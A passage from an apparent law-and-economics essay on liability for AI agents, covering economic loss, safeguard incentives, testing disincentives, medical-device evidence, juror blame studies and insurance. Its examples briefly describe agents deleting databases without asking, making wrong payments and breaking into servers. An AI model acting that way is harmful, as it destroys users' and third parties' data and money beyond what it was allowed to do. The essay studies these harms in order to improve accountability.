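Bishop's article started a long argument. Rizzo (1982), in *The Economic Loss Problem*, called it important but complained that its many qualifications made the basic claim hard to pin down. Dari-Mattiacci and Schäfer (2005), in *Core of Pure Economic Loss*, argue that treating the loss as a transfer leaves out two costs: valuable resources stand idle, and competitors spend money to serve the extra customers. Suppose the shop in outcome (c) loses $30,000 in profit, and a rival gains $20,000 after paying its staff overtime. If customers also spend $3,000 on longer trips, the net loss to society is $13,000.

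The legal line also doesn't separate transfers from real costs very well. The supplier's $60,000 bill for rebuilding its records is a real cost whether or not a court calls data property, because skilled people spent time on work that would otherwise have been unnecessary. If the courier whose van the robot crushed loses deliveries to a rival, part of that loss is a transfer, yet the courier can recover it. Gómez and Ruiz give the example of two workers who each lose a month's wages, one because of an injury and the other because someone carelessly destroyed the workplace. The law treats them differently, though the loss is much the same to each worker.

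The $40,000 payment is a special case because the fraudster gains exactly what the company loses, which makes it a pure transfer in a narrow sense. But successful fraud attracts more fraudsters, and other businesses then have to spend money on defenses. A developer that prevents such payments therefore benefits society, even though the payment itself is a transfer.

In *The Comparative Law and Economics of Pure Economic Loss*, Bussani, Palmer and Parisi propose restating the rule so that it bars only private losses that are not also losses to society. They argue that European courts already come fairly close to this in practice. Their approach would change the analysis of *Robins*, where a dry dock's carelessness put a ship out of use. The owners could ordinarily have claimed for the lost use if they had been running the ship themselves. Because they had chartered it out, the loss fell on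 the charterers, who could not sue, and the dry dock did not have to pay for it.

The restated rule would give developers better incentives, but it would be expensive to apply because a court would have to find out where the shop's customers went and what it cost their new suppliers to serve them. For a $30,000 claim, the expert fees might exceed the loss.

### Which safeguards a developer buys

A developer liable only for physical harm has reason to invest in proximity sensors, speed limits and emergency stops, but much less reason to invest in safeguards against bad payments and deletions. The next table gives four examples, in millions of dollars a year, again on the assumption that half of any financial loss is a transfer.

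| Safeguard | Cost | Physical harm avoided | Financial harm avoided | Saving to society | Liable for physical harm only | Liable for all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity sensor | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Buys | Buys |
| Confirmation before large payments and deletions | 1.0 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | Declines | Buys |
| The safeguard from the main example | 3.0 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 | Declines | Buys |
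| Spare servers to prevent short outages | 2.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | Declines | Buys |

The physical-harm rule gives the developer an incentive to install the sensor, but not to adopt the other two worthwhile safeguards. It also gives no incentive to buy the spare servers, which cost more than they save society. Full liability encourages the developer to adopt all four, including the servers. No-fault compensation for injuries, as Logue proposes, would increase the incentive to install the sensor but not the incentive to add the confirmation step.

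The bias is much stronger for agents that work only with software. In the example, 30 percent of the savings are physical, but for a coding agent the figure might be close to zero unless courts treat erased data as property. Whether they do could therefore affect developers' spending more than any rule about robots.

A liability rule can also discourage developers from adding a guardrail by making them pay when it fails. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, calls this a "perfection tax" and would avoid it by asking whether the guardrail was more dangerous than adequately warned consumers would expect.

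### When customers, banks or reputation fill the gap

A developer that is not liable for financial harm may still buy the safeguard if its customers will pay for it. Suppose $2.5 million of the $4.2 million in financial savings would go to customers and $1.7 million to strangers. If customers understand the benefit, they will pay up to $2.5 million more for the safer agent. The developer also saves $1.8 million in damages for physical harm, so the safeguard is worth up to $4.3 million to the developer, which buys it. If customers recognize only 40 percent of their benefit, the total falls to $2.8 million and the developer does not buy the safeguard.

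Customers are most likely to recognize a risk when they are large, have suffered a loss, or can compare test results. A company that runs hundreds of purchasing agents may insist on a spending limit, while a person who uses an agent twice a year to book flights probably won't read its security report. Neither has much reason to pay to protect the supplier's other customers.

A bank that must refund bad payments has a reason to keep unsafe agents out or demand better controls, but less reason if its terms successfully make customers pay.

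Lawsuits can also deter companies by damaging their reputations, and Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that this often deters them more than the money they have to pay. Negligence suits are especially damaging to reputations because claimants have to investigate what the company did wrong. In the suit over Adam Raine's death, for example, the family alleged that OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. Claimants who don't have to prove fault have less reason to look for such evidence, although they may still look for it in order to seek punitive damages.

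There is some evidence that publicity also changes what companies develop. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo study what happened after late 2009, when the media widely covered accidents in which CT scanners gave patients too much radiation. Using patent and regulatory clearance data, they find that the publicity led companies to develop more technology to reduce radiation risk. Hospitals could see the danger and buy safer equipment.

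An agent that breaks into another company's servers attracts press attention, but one that costs each of 10,000 people $40 may not. Concern for reputation therefore gives developers the most reason to invest in safety when the likely incidents are dramatic and reporters can trace them to a named developer. A shop harmed when an agent wipes its supplier's database might never learn which agent did it.

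### Why liability can discourage risk research

A developer has to find a danger before it can fix it, but finding one can increase its liability. When a developer tests a model and discovers that it sometimes steals, the test report may help a victim prove that the model caused a loss. The report also shows that the developer knew about the danger, which could justify punitive damages. Ramakrishnan argues that developers therefore have a reason not to look too closely, or not to disclose what they find. Manufacturers of toxic chemicals have faced the same incentive.

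Suppose a test costs $500,000 and has a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw that would cause $20 million in harm and cost $5 million to fix. Testing and, if necessary, fixing the flaw has an expected cost of $500,000 + 0.1 × $5 million, or $1 million. Skipping the test has an expected harm of 0.1 × $20 million, or $2 million, so society is better off with the test. But if victims could prove only a quarter of their losses without the test report, the developer would expect to pay just $500,000 in damages if it skipped the test.

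Negligence law also gives developers reasons to test. A jury may decide that a careful developer would have run a test that the defendant skipped, and a developer that did run it can use the results in its defense. In its answer in the Raine case, OpenAI relied on the extensive testing it said it had done. Whether these reasons outweigh the incentive to avoid testing depends on how easily victims can discover that a developer chose not to test.

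Strict liability would still give developers a reason to avoid creating evidence, because evidence of bad conduct could increase punitive damages and victims would have to prove that the model caused their loss. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let anyone download its model. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to show which model the criminal used. If the developer had kept the model on its own servers, the victims might have been able to show this from its logs. Both strict liability and negligence therefore give the developer a reason to allow downloads, but under negligence a jury could hold that choice against it.

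Developers can also shape the evidence by choosing what their systems record. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) considers how the developer of a medical AI can design both the AI's recommendations and the record on which later liability depends. A developer of purchasing agents might, for example, record every user approval in detail but little about why the agent suggested the purchase.

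Research on medical devices suggests that a developer is probably reasonable to expect its published test results to attract lawsuits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually publishes reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions, but between 1999 and 2019 it kept many reports for about 100 types of device in a database the public could not see. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, find that the availability of this information significantly affected the likelihood of litigation.

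In other dangerous industries, regulators often require companies to test products and report hazards. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have similar power over frontier AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are a start, but neither would require a developer to measure how often its agent pays the wrong supplier.

Making developers liable for strangers' financial losses would give them more reason to prevent those losses but less reason to publish research about them. A developer that isn't liable has less to fear from publishing a study of how often fraudsters trick its agents. A legislature that extended liability could reduce this problem by also requiring developers to test how often their agents are tricked.

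### Lessons from medical devices

Critics of liability often claim that it discourages innovation in general. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, use a simple formula to explain why the effect can go either way. The incentive to develop a new technology is:

(profit from new − profit from old) + (risk of old − risk of new) × H

Raising the amount a developer expects to pay for an accident discourages new products that are riskier than the ones they replace and encourages safer ones. Suppose a new agent would earn $1 million a year less than the old one but cut the annual chance of an accident from 5 to 2 percent. If the developer pays $20 million per accident, switching saves an expected $600,000 a year in damages, so it isn't worthwhile. If the developer pays $60 million because it is also liable for financial harm, switching saves an expected $1.8 million a year and is worthwhile.

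Older studies support both halves of this account. Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers in the early 1980s and found that companies with higher liability insurance costs generally spent more on research. The relationship became negative only when those costs were very high. Galasso and Luo studied state laws that capped certain malpractice damages between 1985 and 2005, and found that medical device patents fell by an average of 15 percent after a state adopted a cap. This was apparently because doctors facing less liability had less need for equipment to help them avoid mistakes. Deployers of AI agents might similarly buy more monitoring tools if they had to pay for more of the harm.

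The strongest evidence that liability can harm innovation comes from medical implants. Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its products. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material and earned only a few thousand dollars from it. DuPont eventually won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost the company more than $40 million. Many suppliers stopped selling to implant makers.

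*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the bankruptcy. It excluded jaw and breast implants, the two types directly involved in the lawsuits. In the paper's 2019 draft, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to other device patents. Patents by American companies also fell relative to those by foreign companies, which had better access to other suppliers. That makes it less likely that patients had simply lost interest in implants. DuPont and other suppliers showed no decline in their own polymer research. Congress protected material suppliers in 1998, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later.

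The comparison with AI is fairly close. A general-purpose model is an input to thousands of products, and a small robotics company that builds on it could go bankrupt after an accident, leaving the model's developer as the obvious defendant. The developer might then ban robotics companies from using its model, as chemical companies stopped selling to implant makers. Congress responded by exempting suppliers that took no part in the product's design, much like the rule that protects makers of nondefective components. A similar exemption would work poorly for AI if the model's output caused the dangerous action, since the model's developer may be the only company able to fix the problem.

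Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves have had more limited effects. In a 2024 study, Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. During major litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, defendants were about 40 percent less likely to apply to the FDA to market a new product in the affected category. Other companies' applications in that category also fell, but by less. The decline didn't spread to other categories and disappeared soon after the litigation ended. The companies did not file fewer patents.

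The devices they introduced during and after the litigation were safer, judging by reports of deaths and injuries. This is encouraging for supporters of liability, but seven years is a long time in AI, and a developer may replace its model several times before a court decides whether the original was defective. The developer may also worry that fixing a model quickly will look like admitting it was defective. Federal courts generally don't let claimants use later improvements to prove that an earlier design was defective, but state rules vary.

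All of this evidence concerns products that physically injure people, and most of it measures patents or new products rather than accidents avoided. It suggests that liability for a robot's injuries would push developers toward safer designs without stopping research. It is much less informative about liability for a shop's lost sales, where claims could come from many more people and some of the losses would be transfers.

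### How jurors divide the blame

The share s also depends on how juries assign fault. *Garcia* and similar suits have settled or are still awaiting trial, so researchers have turned to experiments. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four short stories about accidental harm involving AI. In one of the four, a system deleted business data without checking with anyone. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

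About 36 percent of participants had blamed the AI in at least one story. When they could no longer do so, they moved some of the AI's share of the blame to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 answers (73 percent) that had originally blamed the AI. Some participants had increased everyone else's share in proportion. After allowing for that, blame still shifted toward the victim or the user in 27 percent of the answers the researchers could compare.

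Three participants who read about a leaked manuscript each began by assigning 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 percent to the company, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI. One then gave all of the AI's share to the company, raising the company's share to 55 percent. Another divided the AI's share among the other three in proportion to their existing shares, which raised the company's to 47 percent. The third reduced the company's share to 30 percent and blamed the victim and the user more.

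These differences are large enough to change the decision in the main example. Suppose a developer in the company's position is liable for all kinds of harm but pays only its own share. If that share is 55 percent, the safeguard saves the developer $3.3 million and is worth buying for $3 million. At 47 percent it saves $2.82 million, so it is not worth its price. At 30 percent it saves $1.8 million, the same as if the developer were liable only for physical harm.

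In the story about deleted data, the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. With the AI excluded, participants assigned the victim an average of 41 percent of the fault. In one group of 51 answers about this story, 17 put the victim's share between 50 and 70 percent. In some states, a victim who is at least 50 percent at fault recovers nothing. A business like PocketOS, which left a powerful access token where an agent could use it, could face that outcome.

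Nguyen and colleagues propose letting victims collect the full award from any careless deployer or user of generative AI. Study participants who learned about such rules rarely changed their findings to help the victim, so Nguyen and colleagues think juries would not invent fault just to let a victim collect from a rich company. The proposal would help a victim when the AI's user has no money, but not when jurors shift blame to the victim.

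The participants read short descriptions online and decided alone. Real jurors hear lawyers and experts, then deliberate, and a good lawyer would remind them that a company chose to release the AI. The exact percentages probably won't hold in a courtroom, but the tendency to excuse a company from some of the blame for its AI is more likely to persist, especially when the victim also made an obvious mistake.

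### What insurers can do

Insurance protects victims if a developer goes bankrupt, but it can weaken the developer's incentive to be careful. If an insurer charges the same premium whether or not the developer has the $3 million safeguard, the developer gains nothing by buying it. If the insurer inspects the agent and cuts the premium by $6 million when the safeguard is in place, buying it saves the developer $3 million. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends tying premiums to safety standards and certification, and requiring insurance for some uses of AI.

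Many insurers are not yet pricing the risk separately. Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports an estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI is "silent," meaning it comes from policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. In a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered AI-related losses. A developer or deployer with silent coverage may be protected without having to show that its agent is safe, but may find after an accident that the insurer disagrees about what the policy covers.

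Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion makes a wealthy company more careful because the company has to pay for accidents itself. It has less effect on a company with few assets, and it leaves that company's victims with nobody to collect from.

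In 2025 the start-up Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses that occur when an AI tool performs worse than expected. An insurer has to measure how well the tool works before selling such a policy, so the coverage suits an agent that handles thousands of similar invoices better than one that does something different every day. Cyber insurance started with broad exclusions, but Anat Lior told Douglas that AI insurance may not. She expects insurers to revise their policies only after a major loss.

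Requiring insurance could give a small developer a reason to prevent accidents it could never pay for. But Weil and colleagues warn that an AI failure in critical infrastructure could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which may be more than the market can insure. They propose larger punitive damages so that developers pay for such risks before a catastrophe happens, including after near misses. If an agent wiped one hospital's appointment records through a flaw that could have disabled a thousand hospitals, a court could take the larger danger into account when setting damages. This works only if the hospital can sue, which may depend on whether the erased records count as property.
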